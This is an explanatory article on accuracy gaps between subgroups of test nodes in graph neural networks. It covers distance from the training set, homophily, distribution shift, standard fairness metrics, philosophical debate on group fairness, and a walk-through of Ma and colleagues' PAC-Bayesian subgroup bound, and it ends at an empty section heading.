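# Subgroup accuracy gaps in graph learning: fairness as distribution shift from the training set

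## What is a subgroup accuracy gap in graph learning?

Graph learning is machine learning on networks, also called graphs. A graph consists of nodes and the links between them, such as users and friendships in a social network or papers and citations in an academic one. *Graph Learning* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists drug discovery, fraud detection and recommender systems among its uses. One standard task is node classification, which is predicting a label for each node when only some nodes have labels. The label might be a paper's research field or whether an account is fraudulent. Each node also has features, which are numbers that describe the node itself, for example by recording which words occur in a paper.

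Links and features are often easy to collect, but a person usually has to assign labels. So in the usual setting, called transductive, the whole network is available during training, including every node's features and links, and only the labels are missing for most nodes. The labelled nodes the model learns from form the training set, and researchers draw the test nodes from the rest. *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Deng and Mei, 2021) uses a common split of 20 random training nodes from each class and 1,000 test nodes. On Cora, a citation network with seven classes, the model therefore learns from 140 labels.

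Researchers then usually report one number, the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly. This is an average, and the model may do much better on some test nodes than on others. The difference in accuracy between subgroups of test nodes is the subgroup accuracy gap, also called accuracy disparity.

### How a GNN classifies a node

A graph neural network (GNN) combines each node's features with those of its neighbours before predicting. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues, 2025) describes the dominant design as a stack of layers. In each layer, every node merges its neighbours' current feature lists into one and combines the result with its own list. After one layer, a node's list reflects its direct neighbours, and after two it also reflects their neighbours. An ordinary neural network then predicts a label from the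 final list. Training adjusts the model's weights until its predictions fit the labels in the training set, and the model then uses the same weights to predict labels for every other node.

Models differ in how they merge. Some give every neighbour a fixed weight, while graph attention networks learn how much each neighbour should count. Without the learned parts, what remains is close to plain averaging, and Ma and colleagues use plain averaging to describe where a node sits relative to the training set. Their formula is

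Z = (D + I)⁻¹(A + I)(D + I)⁻¹(A + I)X

X has one row of features per node. A is a matrix of ones and zeros showing which nodes are linked. D holds each node's degree, or number of neighbours, and adding I counts each node as its own neighbour. Multiplying by (D + I)⁻¹(A + I) replaces each node's features with the mean over the node and its neighbours. The formula does this twice, and the rows of Z are the resulting features.

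A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a neural network that takes only a node's own features as input, not its links. Ma and colleagues point out that an MLP amounts to a GNN whose averaging step changes nothing. This makes it a natural control, because when the two models differ on the same nodes, the links are the first explanation to check.

### A path of five nodes

Suppose five nodes are linked in a row and have one feature each, with values 0, 0, 0, 6 and 12. One round of averaging over each node and its neighbours gives 0, 0, 2, 6 and 9. Node 3's new value is the average of its own 0 and its neighbours' 0 and 6. Node 5 has only one neighbour, so its new value is the average of 12 and 6.

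Suppose node 1 is the only training node. The aggregated-feature distance of a test node is the distance from its aggregated features to those of the closest training node. This is the straight-line distance between two rows of Z, which for a single feature is the absolute difference between two numbers. The shortest-path distance, also called geodesic distance, is the number of links from the test node to the nearest training node.

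| Node | Feature | After one round of averaging | Aggregated-feature distance | Shortest-path distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

An MLP receives the same input, 0, for nodes 1, 2 and 3, so it must give them the same prediction. In a GNN, one round of averaging makes node 3 slightly different from nodes 1 and 2, because it mixes in some of node 4's feature. A second round gives roughly 0, 0.7, 2.7, 5.7 and 7.5. The order is unchanged, but the range is smaller because averaging brings the values of neighbouring nodes closer together.

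Both distances rise along this path, but they measure different things and can disagree. If node 5 joins the training set, node 4 is one link from a training node and node 3 is still two links away. But node 3 is closer by aggregated features, at a distance of 2 against 3 for node 4. The shortest-path distance is also coarser. Ma and colleagues note that when a compact network has many training nodes, most test nodes are one or two links from one of them, so the measure hardly distinguishes those test nodes.

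Anyone with the network and the list of training nodes can compute both distances before the model makes any predictions, because neither uses the label of a test node. Both distances depend on the choice of training set, but a node's degree does not.

### Subgroups, gaps and homophily

A subgroup is any chosen subset of the test nodes. It can be based on a personal attribute such as gender, on position in the network, or on an arbitrary partition. If a model correctly classifies 90 per cent of one half of the test nodes and 70 per cent of the other half, its overall accuracy is 80 per cent, but the gap between the two subgroups is 20 percentage points.

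Because the definition allows any subgroup, someone could put every misclassified node into one subgroup and report a gap of 100 points for any model that makes mistakes. A gap is informative only when the choice of subgroup doesn't depend on the model's errors. Subgroups based on distance from the training set, degree or gender all meet that condition.

These gaps also appear in recent models. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, tested twelve methods, from simple network embeddings to recent pretrained graph models, and compared accuracy on the fifth of test nodes with the highest degree and the fifth with the lowest. Most methods were more accurate on the high-degree nodes in the four networks the paper highlights. The size of the gap varied a good deal. For example, the gap for GFT, a pretrained model, was 14.58 points on WikiCS, a network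 of Wikipedia articles, and 3.62 points on a network of photography products. A gap depends on the model, the network and how the nodes are divided, so the gap measured for one combination is a poor guide to the gap for another.

Some subgroups are defined by the labels around a node. Local homophily is the share of a node's neighbours that have the same label as the node. If nodes 1 to 3 in the path above belong to class A and nodes 4 and 5 to class B, the local homophily of the five nodes is 1, 1, ½, ½ and 1. If the labels alternate along the path, it is 0 everywhere. In *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) call a node homophilic when this share is above one half, and heterophilic when the pattern is opposite. All four networks they examined contained both kinds of node, including two citation networks where most nodes are homophilic.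 Unlike the two distances, local homophily depends on the labels of the test nodes and their neighbours, so in practice nobody can compute it exactly in advance.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Distribution shift is any mismatch between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an everyday example of each kind that is relevant here.

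Covariate shift means that the inputs are distributed differently in training and test, while the relation between input and label stays the same. In the chapter's example, a model is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still labeled a cat, but the training set contained nothing that looks like one.

Concept shift means that the relation of input to label differs between training and test. The chapter's example is the name for a soft drink, which is "soda" in some parts of the United States and "pop" in others. A system that has learned the usage of one region will choose the wrong word elsewhere, however many drinks it was trained on.

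Under covariate shift, one can give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the test data, if the training set contains any. Under concept shift, the old labels are wrong for the new cases, and in the extreme the only fix is to collect new labels.

On a network, the input to a prediction includes the links as well as the features. In *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore extend covariate shift and concept shift to cover links, and add that researchers also apply both terms to the representations a model computes internally. (They use concept shift somewhat more broadly, to include a change in what the inputs of a given class look like.) Aggregated features are a simple version of such a representation. Covariate shift then means that test nodes have aggregated features unlike those of the training nodes, as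 when the only training node is at 0 and nodes 4 and 5 are at 6 and 9.

On a network, averaging a node's features with its neighbours' can create concept shift. Suppose every node of class A has the feature 0 and every node of class B has the feature 12. An A node with one A neighbour and one B neighbour averages 0, 0 and 12 to get 4. A B node with two A neighbours averages 12, 0 and 0 and also gets 4. The two nodes now have the same aggregated feature but different labels, although an MLP would separate them using their own features, 0 and 12. The two cases differ in local homophily, which is ½ for the A node and 0 for the B node. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, also connects concept shift in network structure with homophily.

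### Why a random split still leaves a shift

It is easy to see why training and test nodes would differ in many applications. A web crawler follows links outward from a starting page, so the pages it reaches first lie close together. People who label web pages may begin with the most visited ones. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2023) gives these examples and proposes test splits that imitate them. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026), a paper on estimating how common each label is in a network, uses "structural covariate shift" for the case where the training data come from a different region of the network than the test data.

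Bazhenov and colleagues observe that most graph datasets avoid that situation by splitting the nodes into training and test sets uniformly at random. The test set as a whole then resembles the training set, apart from chance differences, but some parts of it do not.

Suppose a hundred nodes have aggregated features 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, and a random draw labels the five nodes at 8, 31, 40, 66 and 71. The labelled nodes average about 43 and the unlabelled ones about 50, and both sets are spread over most of the scale. The fifteen test nodes farthest from the training set by aggregated-feature distance are those from 85 to 99, which are between 14 and 28 units from the closest training node. Five labels cannot cover a hundred positions evenly, so even a sound random draw leaves some regions uncovered, and ranking by distance picks out the nodes there.

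Chance is only part of the cause, because some nodes are far from most of the training sets that could be drawn. In the five-node path, if each of the other four nodes in turn is the only training node, the average aggregated-feature distance to it is 3.75 for node 3, in the middle, and 7 for node 5, at the end. A larger training set leaves fewer nodes far from any training node. Han, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Label Position Bias in Graph Neural Networks*, found that the advantage of nodes close to labelled ones became less noticeable at high labelling rates, when most test nodes have a labelled node within two links.

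Random splits also leave concept shift in place. A random draw from a mostly homophilic network yields mostly homophilic training nodes, so a subgroup of test nodes with low local homophily follows a pattern that is rare in the training set.

Vasileiou and colleagues explain that node prediction has no obvious population, or distribution, from which the examples come, and that theorists have defined one in different ways. Ma and colleagues treat the network and its features as fixed and only the labels as random. The training set and a test subgroup are then two sets of nodes in the same network, and a shift between them is a difference in their aggregated features or in how those features relate to labels.

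When the nodes are people, being far from the training set can harm them. Han and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a financial system that misjudges people far from the labelled ones and so denies them access to money. Ma and colleagues proved a bound on a subgroup's error that loosens as its aggregated-feature distance from the training set grows. This led them to expect lower accuracy for distant subgroups, which they described as unfair. Their notion of unfairness applies even when the subgroups aren't defined by a sensitive attribute such as gender or race, since a node can be at a disadvantage merely because the labelled nodes are unlike it.

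## How does this gap differ from a disparity between demographic groups?

Most research on fairness in graph learning begins with a sensitive attribute, a personal characteristic such as gender or race that defines a protected group. Researchers divide the people in a network by that attribute and check whether the model treats the groups alike. Ma and colleagues noted in 2021 that few studies had looked for unfairness arising from the network's structure when no such attribute was known. A model can have a large accuracy gap between nodes near the training set and nodes far from it, but none between men and women. The usual measures of gender fairness would not reveal that gap.

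### Measures for a sensitive attribute

Suppose the label is binary, for example whether a person will repay a loan (1) or not (0), and the attribute s also has two values. Let y be a person's true label and ŷ the model's prediction. The statistical parity difference, also called the demographic parity difference, is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions:

ΔSP = |P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1)|

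If the model predicts repayment for 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, ΔSP is 0.1, whoever would in fact repay. The equal opportunity difference does take the true labels into account, because it compares only people whose true label is positive:

ΔEO = |P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1)|

Each term is a true positive rate, the share of a group's truly positive members for whom the model predicts the positive label. Accuracy parity holds when the model is equally accurate for both groups, and the corresponding difference is

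ΔAcc = |P(ŷ = y | s = 0) − P(ŷ = y | s = 1)|

An accuracy disparity between demographic groups is a subgroup accuracy gap whose subgroups are demographic. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), Richard Berk and colleagues call the absence of such a gap "overall accuracy equality" and explain that researchers seldom use this measure because it doesn't separate accuracy on positive cases from accuracy on negative ones. Suppose two groups each have 100 people, 50 of them positive cases. If a model wrongly rejects ten people in the first group and wrongly accepts ten in the second, and makes no other errors, its accuracy is 90 per cent in both, but its true positive rate is 80 per cent in the first and 100 per cent in the second.

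Studies of fair graph neural networks (GNNs) still usually measure fairness by differences in statistical parity (ΔSP) and equal opportunity (ΔEO). Lu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*, tested their method on five networks, with nationality, gender, age, race or region as the sensitive attribute, and reported ΔSP, ΔEO and a single accuracy figure for all the evaluated nodes together. *FairGSE* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes group fairness, commonly measured by ΔSP and ΔEO, as the primary focus of research on fair GNNs. *Grad2Fair* (2026), a method for cases where demographic data are missing, is also evaluated with these two measures.

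Both measures need a label that counts as the positive one. *Let's Grow an Unbiased Community* (2025) contains a version of statistical parity for several classes, which is half the sum, over all classes, of the difference between groups in how often the model predicts that class. But in a citation network, a paper gains no advantage from being assigned to one research field over another. The model can still pick the wrong field, so accuracy is the natural thing to compare there.

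### Equal rates with unequal accuracy

The following numbers, for two groups of 100 people, make both standard differences zero.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 50 | 20 |
| True positives | 45 | 18 |
| False positives | 5 | 32 |
| Rate of positive predictions | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 66% |

Group B has fewer truly positive members, so the model can reach the same rate of positive predictions only by adding false positives. The size of the resulting gap follows from three quantities. Let r be the rate of positive predictions and t the true positive rate, both equal across the groups, and let π be a group's base rate, meaning the share of its members who are truly positive. The model misses (1 − t)π of the group and wrongly accepts r − tπ of it, so its error rate is r + (1 − 2t)π. Comparing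 the two groups cancels r and leaves

accuracy of A − accuracy of B = (π_A − π_B)(2t − 1)

The accuracy gap here is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 points. So when base rates differ and t is above one half, a model that satisfies both criteria exactly must be less accurate for the group with the lower base rate. Raising t while still satisfying both criteria widens the gap.

The extreme case is a model that predicts the positive label for everyone. Both differences are then zero, but accuracy is 50 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B. Ye and colleagues found that existing methods tended towards this on a network of credit card customers, where the label is whether a customer defaults. One method, FairSIN, had a false positive rate close to 100 per cent, which means it classified nearly all customers as defaulters. Ye and colleagues' method reduced the false positive rate by 39 per cent compared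 with earlier fairness-aware models, with a comparable improvement on the two standard measures.

### A gap that a comparison by gender hides

Suppose that half the women and half the men in a network are near the training set and the rest are far from it, and that the model's accuracy is 90 per cent for near nodes and 60 per cent for far ones. Accuracy is then 75 per cent for both genders, so accuracy parity holds for gender, although the model errs four times as often on far nodes as on near ones. If both genders also have the same mix of error types and the same base rates, ΔSP and ΔEO are zero too.

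If women and men are unevenly spread between near and far from the training set, part of the accuracy gap between near and far appears as a gender gap. For example, if 70 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men are near the training set, accuracy is 81 per cent for women and 69 per cent for men. This 12-point gender gap is the difference in the near shares, 0.4, multiplied by the 30-point gap between near and far. Whether real networks have such an uneven spread has to be checked with data.

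### Who belongs to the disadvantaged group

Gender and race are social categories that exist before anyone trains a model, whereas the researcher decides which nodes count as far from the training set. Ma and colleagues ranked the test nodes by distance from the training set and split the ranking into five equal parts, so there was always a farthest fifth, even if those nodes were close to the training set. The 2025 survey *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning* distinguishes structural fairness, which is equal treatment of nodes regardless of their degree or connectivity, from group fairness, which is equal treatment across sensitive attributes.

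The nodes in the far group also change with the training set. In the path of five nodes, node 5 is the farthest when node 1 is the only training node, and node 1 is the farthest when node 5 is. Ma and colleagues averaged their results over 40 random splits, and each split could put different nodes in the farthest fifth. Redrawing the training set doesn't change a person's gender. Subgroups based on degree are a mixed case, because they don't depend on the training set either, but degree is a property of the network rather than the person.

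The causes also differ, although both can involve averaging over neighbours. Lu and colleagues explain that people often link to others of the same gender, race or region. When a GNN averages repeatedly over such neighbours, the resulting features reveal a person's group even if the attribute is not an input, so the model's predictions can depend on the group. According to Ma and colleagues, a model does badly on a far node because the training set contains few labelled nodes with similar aggregated features. That can happen even in a network whose links are unrelated to gender.

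Researchers can measure a distance gap without demographic data, whereas measuring a gender gap requires knowing people's gender, at least for a test sample. This makes the distance gap easier to audit in practice, since organisations often have no record of race or gender.

Law and ethics treat a gap based on distance from the training set differently from a disparity between demographic groups. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, defines discrimination as treatment that systematically disadvantages one social group relative to others. Race and gender matter because they have shaped people's access to work, education, credit and housing all at once. The chapter contrasts this with an employer who rejects left-handed applicants, which is arbitrary but would become a serious injustice only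 if left-handed people began to lose opportunities everywhere. Discrimination law covers characteristics such as race and gender but not distance from a training set, so a person far from the training set who brought a legal complaint would probably have to show that the gap falls on a protected group.

The chapter gives six accounts of why discrimination is wrong, and some fit far nodes better than others. Nobody is prejudiced against far nodes or demeans them by labelling other nodes. But one account objects to judging people by characteristics they cannot control, and people cannot control whose labels an organisation collects. Another objects to needlessly coarse generalisations, and classifying a far person using labels from people unlike them comes close to that. All six accounts, though, concern systematic disadvantage to a social group, which one inaccurate model doesn't produce by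 itself.

### Subgroup gaps as shift in other fields

Researchers outside graph learning also explain accuracy gaps by distribution shift, but they usually mean a difference between two populations, such as patients of different ethnic groups, whereas Ma and colleagues mean a difference between a test subgroup and the training set. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest analysis. A disaggregated evaluation reports performance separately for each subgroup.

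They consider inputs X, a binary label Y and a subgroup A, and distinguish cases by the direction of cause. Sometimes the inputs help to bring about the label, as when a person's habits affect later illness. Sometimes the label produces the inputs, as when a disease produces symptoms. In each direction, subgroups can differ in two basic ways:

| Type of shift | Direction of cause | What differs between subgroups | What stays the same |
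|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs to label | How common each input is | The chance of each label, given the input |
| Outcome shift | Inputs to label | The chance of each label, given the input | How common each input is |
| Label shift | Label to inputs | How common each label is | The inputs that each label produces |
| Presentation shift | Label to inputs | The inputs that each label produces | How common each label is |

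Pfohl and colleagues then ask how the best possible predictor, trained on unlimited and representative data, would perform. Such a predictor does not guarantee equal average performance across subgroups in any of the four cases. An accuracy gap therefore does not prove that the model is badly built, and closing it may require making predictions for some group worse than they need to be.

Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* gives an example of an accuracy gap that arises under covariate shift. Each person randomly receives a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Room A has 12 people with coins marked 0.75 and 8 with coins marked 0.125, while room B has 10 people with 0.6 and 10 with 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as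 their labels indicate, the algorithm makes 4 errors among the 20 people in room A and 8 among the 20 in room B. The label means the same thing in both rooms, and no other algorithm would have a lower expected error rate. The algorithm makes more errors in room B because the coins there have chances closer to one half.

Under covariate shift, adding the subgroup as an input does not improve the best predictor, which performs equally well for people in different subgroups who have identical inputs. Under outcome shift and presentation shift, the best prediction rule differs between subgroups, so giving the model the subgroup as an input should improve its predictions. Accuracy can still differ between subgroups afterwards, because one subgroup's outcomes may be harder to predict.

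Under label shift, subgroups can have equal opportunity but different accuracy. If the model doesn't use the subgroup as an input, its true and false positive rates are the same in every subgroup, so ΔEO is zero. Accuracy still depends on how common each label is. With a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 40 per cent, accuracy is 75 per cent in a subgroup where half the people are positive and 66 per cent in one where a fifth are. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) contains a related result about shift over time. When base rates change within groups after training, statistical parity can fail even if the classifier stays the same.

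To find out which shift explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues propose reweighting the whole population until its mix of inputs matches that of one subgroup, then comparing performance on the reweighted population with performance on the subgroup. If the two agree, the mix of inputs explains the gap. On US census data divided by race and ethnicity, the mix of inputs explained more of the gaps in predicting whether someone earns over $50,000 than of those in predicting whether someone has public health insurance.

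This method cannot distinguish covariate shift from a change in the relation between features and labels when the subgroups are near and far nodes. Once the training set is fixed, a node's aggregated features determine its distance from that set, and therefore its subgroup. Pfohl and colleagues show that when inputs reveal the subgroup, controlling for inputs appears to explain the gap whatever the underlying cause, so the test would always give the same answer for near and far nodes.

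Pfohl and colleagues study errors that would remain even with unlimited data, while Ma and colleagues study errors that arise because the training set is small and some nodes are far from it. More data would not make a coin toss easier to predict, but labeling more nodes near the distant ones should improve predictions for them, unless their labels are also hard to predict for other reasons. A measured gap can contain both kinds of error. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled evaluation can't separate errors due to poor fit, for instance where a group is underrepresented, from errors that no model could avoid, and they leave that separation to future work. Until someone separates the two for a particular network, equal accuracy for near and distant nodes is a doubtful target, because reaching it may require lowering accuracy for the near nodes.

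### Is a gap between arbitrary subsets unfair?

Ma and colleagues go directly from a looser error bound for subgroups far from the training set to the claim that this is unfair to them. An obvious objection is that every imperfect model does worse on some nodes than on others, which is a reason to improve the model but does not make it unjust to anyone.

*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2024) gives the standard reason for requiring equal error rates only across protected or socially salient groups, which is that some artificially defined group would otherwise always violate the requirement. *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (2022) proves this for a court that decides by fixed rules and sometimes convicts innocent people. The facts that lead the court to acquit divide innocent defendants into two groups, one always acquitted and the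 other always convicted. Equal accuracy across all subsets therefore requires a procedure that is perfect or involves chance.

In Hedden's rooms example, the groups differ in accuracy, yet nobody has been unfair. He examines eleven statistical criteria, including statistical parity, equal true positive rates and equal overall error rates. The coin algorithm violates ten of them, and he concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness. He concedes that race and gender are unlike rooms, because they have a history of oppression and influence how people live, and that a violation can be evidence of unfairness. *People are not coins* (2022), in its summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, replies that his argument doesn't apply to most current automated decision systems, and that the criteria might be necessary for some of those systems.

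The best reply on behalf of far nodes is that their distance affects the model's predictions, if Ma and colleagues are right. Di Bello and colleagues explain that the rooms seem harmless because they have no such effect. If a person had been in the other room, the algorithm would have read the same coin and predicted the same thing. But if the organisation had labelled one of a far person's neighbours, the model might well have judged that person correctly. The person can therefore object to the organisation's choice of whom to label, because a different choice might well have prevented the error. Members of an arbitrary subset assembled from a model's mistakes have no such complaint, because the errors put them in the subset and their membership did not cause the errors.

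Di Bello and colleagues don't consider an uneven risk of error unfair just because a trait causes it. In their example, a burglar leaves a size 10 footprint, so among innocent people only those with size 10 feet risk a wrongful conviction. They don't think relying on the footprint is unfair. Their principle covers only errors that people suffer because of protected or socially salient characteristics, and distance from a training set is not normally such a characteristic.

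Loi, Herlitz and Heidari defend a broader principle, under which a decision rule is unfair when people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different statistical prospects, whether or not any socially salient trait is involved. Suppose two applicants are equally likely to repay a loan, but the model is less likely to approve one of them only because that applicant is less like the bank's labelled customers. Similarity to those customers is no evidence about who will repay, so it does not justify different treatment, and the result is unfair under this principle without any reference to gender or race. By contrast, a footprint left at a burglary can justify treating suspects differently because it is evidence about who committed the crime.

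This reply succeeds only where the prediction is used to decide something that affects a person. Narayanan argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people, and that we have to look at the organisation that uses them. Ma and colleagues report their main results on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, which are citation networks. Predicting the wrong research field for a paper far from the training set is little more than a performance problem. The same pattern in a network of loan applicants would be unfair on the broader principle. It would be more seriously unfair if lenders kept collecting labels from the same kinds of customer, because the same people would then be far from each new training set.

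## Why should distance from the training set lower accuracy?

A person far from the training set has grounds for complaint only if the distance itself makes the model less accurate for them. Ma and colleagues proved a bound that loosens with distance, which gives a mathematical reason to expect lower accuracy farther from the training set.

Suppose that labels change gradually with aggregated features, and that the model gives similar scores to nodes with similar aggregated features. A test node close to a training node then probably has the same label and gets the same prediction, so if the model is right about the training node, it is probably right about the test node too. For a test node further away, the label is more likely to differ and the prediction may differ too, so success on the training set is weaker evidence that the model is right about that node.

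### Random labels and the margin loss

Only the labels are random here. Given the nodes' aggregated features, the labels are drawn independently, and each label's probabilities depend only on that node's aggregated features. For example, nodes with one particular value of these features might have a 90 per cent chance of being in class A and a 10 per cent chance of class B.

Vasileiou and colleagues describe two alternatives. One draws a network, a node and its label together from a distribution, and the other draws pairs of node and label from a single fixed network. In both, training and test nodes are independent draws from the same source, so they can differ only by chance. With fixed nodes, the subgroup can differ from the training set by any amount.

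A model gives each node a score for each of K classes and predicts the class with the highest score. A node's margin is the score of its true class minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The margin loss at a threshold γ is the share of nodes whose margin is γ or less, which at γ = 0 is the ordinary error rate. For example, a node that scores 2.0 for its true class and at most 1.5 for any other has a margin of 0.5, so it counts as correct at γ = 0 and as an error at γ = 1. A node whose margin exceeds a positive γ stays correctly classified even if its scores shift slightly.

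L̂₀(γ) is the margin loss on the training set, computed with the observed labels. L₀(γ) and Lₘ(γ) are the expected margin losses on the training set and on subgroup m, averaged over the labels the nodes might have had.

### What a PAC-Bayesian bound is

Under a generalisation bound, the error on unseen data is, with high probability, at most the error on the training data plus a penalty. In a PAC-Bayesian bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), we fix a probability distribution P over models before seeing any training labels, and training produces a second distribution Q. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q is from P. A model that moved far from its starting point to fit a few labels may have fitted chance patterns in them.

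Ma and colleagues adapt this to subgroups. Their first theorem holds for any subgroup, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training labels:

Lₘ(γ/2) ≤ L̂₀(γ) + (1/λ) [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + λ²/(4N₀) + D ]

Both losses are averages over the models in Q, N₀ is the number of training nodes, and λ is any positive number. If λ is the square root of N₀, the terms with δ and N₀ shrink as the training set grows. With the 140 labels in the Cora experiments and δ = 0.05, those two terms add about 0.27 to the bound.

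The remaining term, D, is the expected loss discrepancy between the subgroup and the training set:

D = ln E[ exp( λ (Lₘ(γ/2) − L₀(γ)) ) ]

E averages over models from P, so D doesn't depend on the training labels. If every model in P had a loss 0.1 higher on the subgroup than on the training set, D would be 0.1λ and would add 0.1 to the bound. When all nodes come from one distribution, the two expected losses are equal at the same threshold, so D cannot be positive and the term drops out, which is why ordinary bounds don't include it.

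The proof uses a standard inequality to replace an average over Q with one over P, which adds a KL(Q‖P) term. This leaves the gap between the subgroup's expected loss and the training loss on the observed labels. Part of that gap comes from random variation in the training labels. Because the labels are independent, Hoeffding's inequality bounds this part's contribution by λ²/(4N₀). The rest, which gives rise to D, is the difference between the expected losses on the subgroup and on the training nodes, and averaging over labels does not remove it.

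In practice people use a single trained network rather than a random draw from Q. A second theorem covers this case by taking Q to be the distribution obtained by making small random changes to the trained network's weights. The changes must be small enough that, with probability above one half, every score in the training set and the subgroup moves by less than γ/8. The margin allows for these changes, and the divergence term in the bound roughly doubles.

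### From distance to loss

D can be arbitrarily large if the labels in the subgroup behave quite differently from those in the training set, so any useful limit on it needs assumptions. The distance from subgroup m to the training set is

εₘ = max over j in the subgroup of ( min over i in the training set of ‖Zᵢ − Zⱼ‖ )

where Zᵢ is the row of aggregated features for node i. For each node in the subgroup, one finds the closest training node, and εₘ is the largest of these distances. One remote node therefore sets the value for its whole subgroup.

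The main assumption is that label probabilities change smoothly with a node's aggregated features. Let ηₖ(i) be the probability that node i has label k. If two nodes' aggregated features are a distance d apart, their values of ηₖ differ by at most cd, where c is the Lipschitz constant. For example, if c = 0.05, one unit of distance changes the probability of any label by at most 5 percentage points.

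The GNN must also compute aggregated features by a fixed rule and then pass them to an MLP with L layers. Each layer can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most a factor that depends on its weights. If T is the largest of these factors, two nodes whose aggregated features are εₘ apart get scores that differ by at most εₘTᴸ.

Suppose the weights are small enough that εₘTᴸ is at most γ/4. Pair a subgroup node j with a training node i within distance εₘ of it. No score differs by more than γ/4 between the two nodes, so the gap between any two scores differs by at most γ/2. Now let ℓⱼ(k) be 1 if node j would have a margin of γ/2 or less with label k, and 0 otherwise. Let ℓᵢ(k) be the same for node i with the threshold γ. The expected loss of j minus that of i is

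Σₖ ηₖ(j) [ℓⱼ(k) − ℓᵢ(k)] + Σₖ [ηₖ(j) − ηₖ(i)] ℓᵢ(k)

The sum on the left compares the model's scores at the two nodes. It cannot be positive, because any label that leaves j with a margin of γ/2 or less leaves i with a margin of γ or less. The sum on the right compares the label probabilities. It has K terms, and each is at most cεₘ. Averaging over all the pairs gives the key inequality:

Lₘ(γ/2) − L₀(γ) ≤ cKεₘ

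The condition on the weights means that if a training node has a margin above γ, every subgroup node paired with it gets the same prediction. The model's extra errors come from nodes whose labels have changed over the distance from the training node.

The derivation doesn't apply to networks with larger weights, which can switch their predictions between two nearby nodes. Ma and colleagues therefore also assume that, among networks in P with large weights, the subgroup's loss very rarely exceeds the training loss by more than cKεₘ plus a small allowance that shrinks as the training set grows. They choose P so that most of its networks have small weights. Together these steps give D ≤ ln 3 + λcKεₘ, so the discrepancy adds about cKεₘ to the bound.

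The path of five nodes shows the size of this term. Node 1 is the only training node, and after one round of averaging the aggregated features are 0, 0, 2, 6 and 9. Let K = 2 and c = 0.05. For the subgroup of nodes 2 and 3, εₘ is 2 and the term is 0.05 × 2 × 2 = 0.2. For nodes 4 and 5, εₘ is 9 and the term is 0.9. The condition on the weights is also tighter for nodes 4 and 5, where Tᴸ can be at most γ/36, compared with γ/8 for nodes 2 and 3.

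### The full theorem

Theorem 3 puts these pieces together. For a trained GNN of the required form and a large enough training set, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Lₘ(0) ≤ L̂₀(γ) + O( cKεₘ + εₘ^(2/L) · b Σ‖W‖² / ((γ/8)^(2/L) N₀^α) + 1/N₀^(1−2α) + (1/N₀^(2α)) · ln[ LC(2Bₘ)^(1/L) / (γ^(1/L) δ) ] )

Lₘ(0) is the subgroup's ordinary error rate, and the O means the expression in brackets holds up to a constant factor. α lies between 0 and ¼ and comes from the assumption about large weights. Σ‖W‖² is the sum of all squared weights, and b is the width of the largest hidden layer. C limits the size of each layer's weights, and Bₘ is the length of the longest aggregated feature vector in the training set or the subgroup.

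| Term | What it measures | With more training nodes |
|---|---|---|
| L̂₀(γ) | Training nodes with a margin of γ or less | Depends on how well the model fits them |
| cKεₘ | Change in label probabilities over the distance | Shrinks only if new training nodes lie closer to the subgroup |
| Term with Σ‖W‖² | Size of the network's weights, magnified by distance | Shrinks, slowly |
| 1/N₀^(1−2α) | Luck in the training labels | Shrinks |
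| Logarithmic term | Required confidence, and the range of possible weights | Shrinks |

Distance appears in both cKεₘ and the term with Σ‖W‖². It affects the second term because a more distant subgroup requires a P with smaller weights, which puts the trained network further from P. At a fixed distance, every added term except cKεₘ disappears as the training set grows, so labelling many more nodes in a well-covered region does little for a subgroup in an uncovered one.

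Ma and colleagues conclude that choosing training nodes unevenly, so that some test nodes are far from the training set, will probably produce a large accuracy gap. They also conclude that a single training node close to many test nodes can shift the predictions for those nodes towards its own class, because nodes with similar aggregated features get similar predictions.

### Upper limits and actual errors

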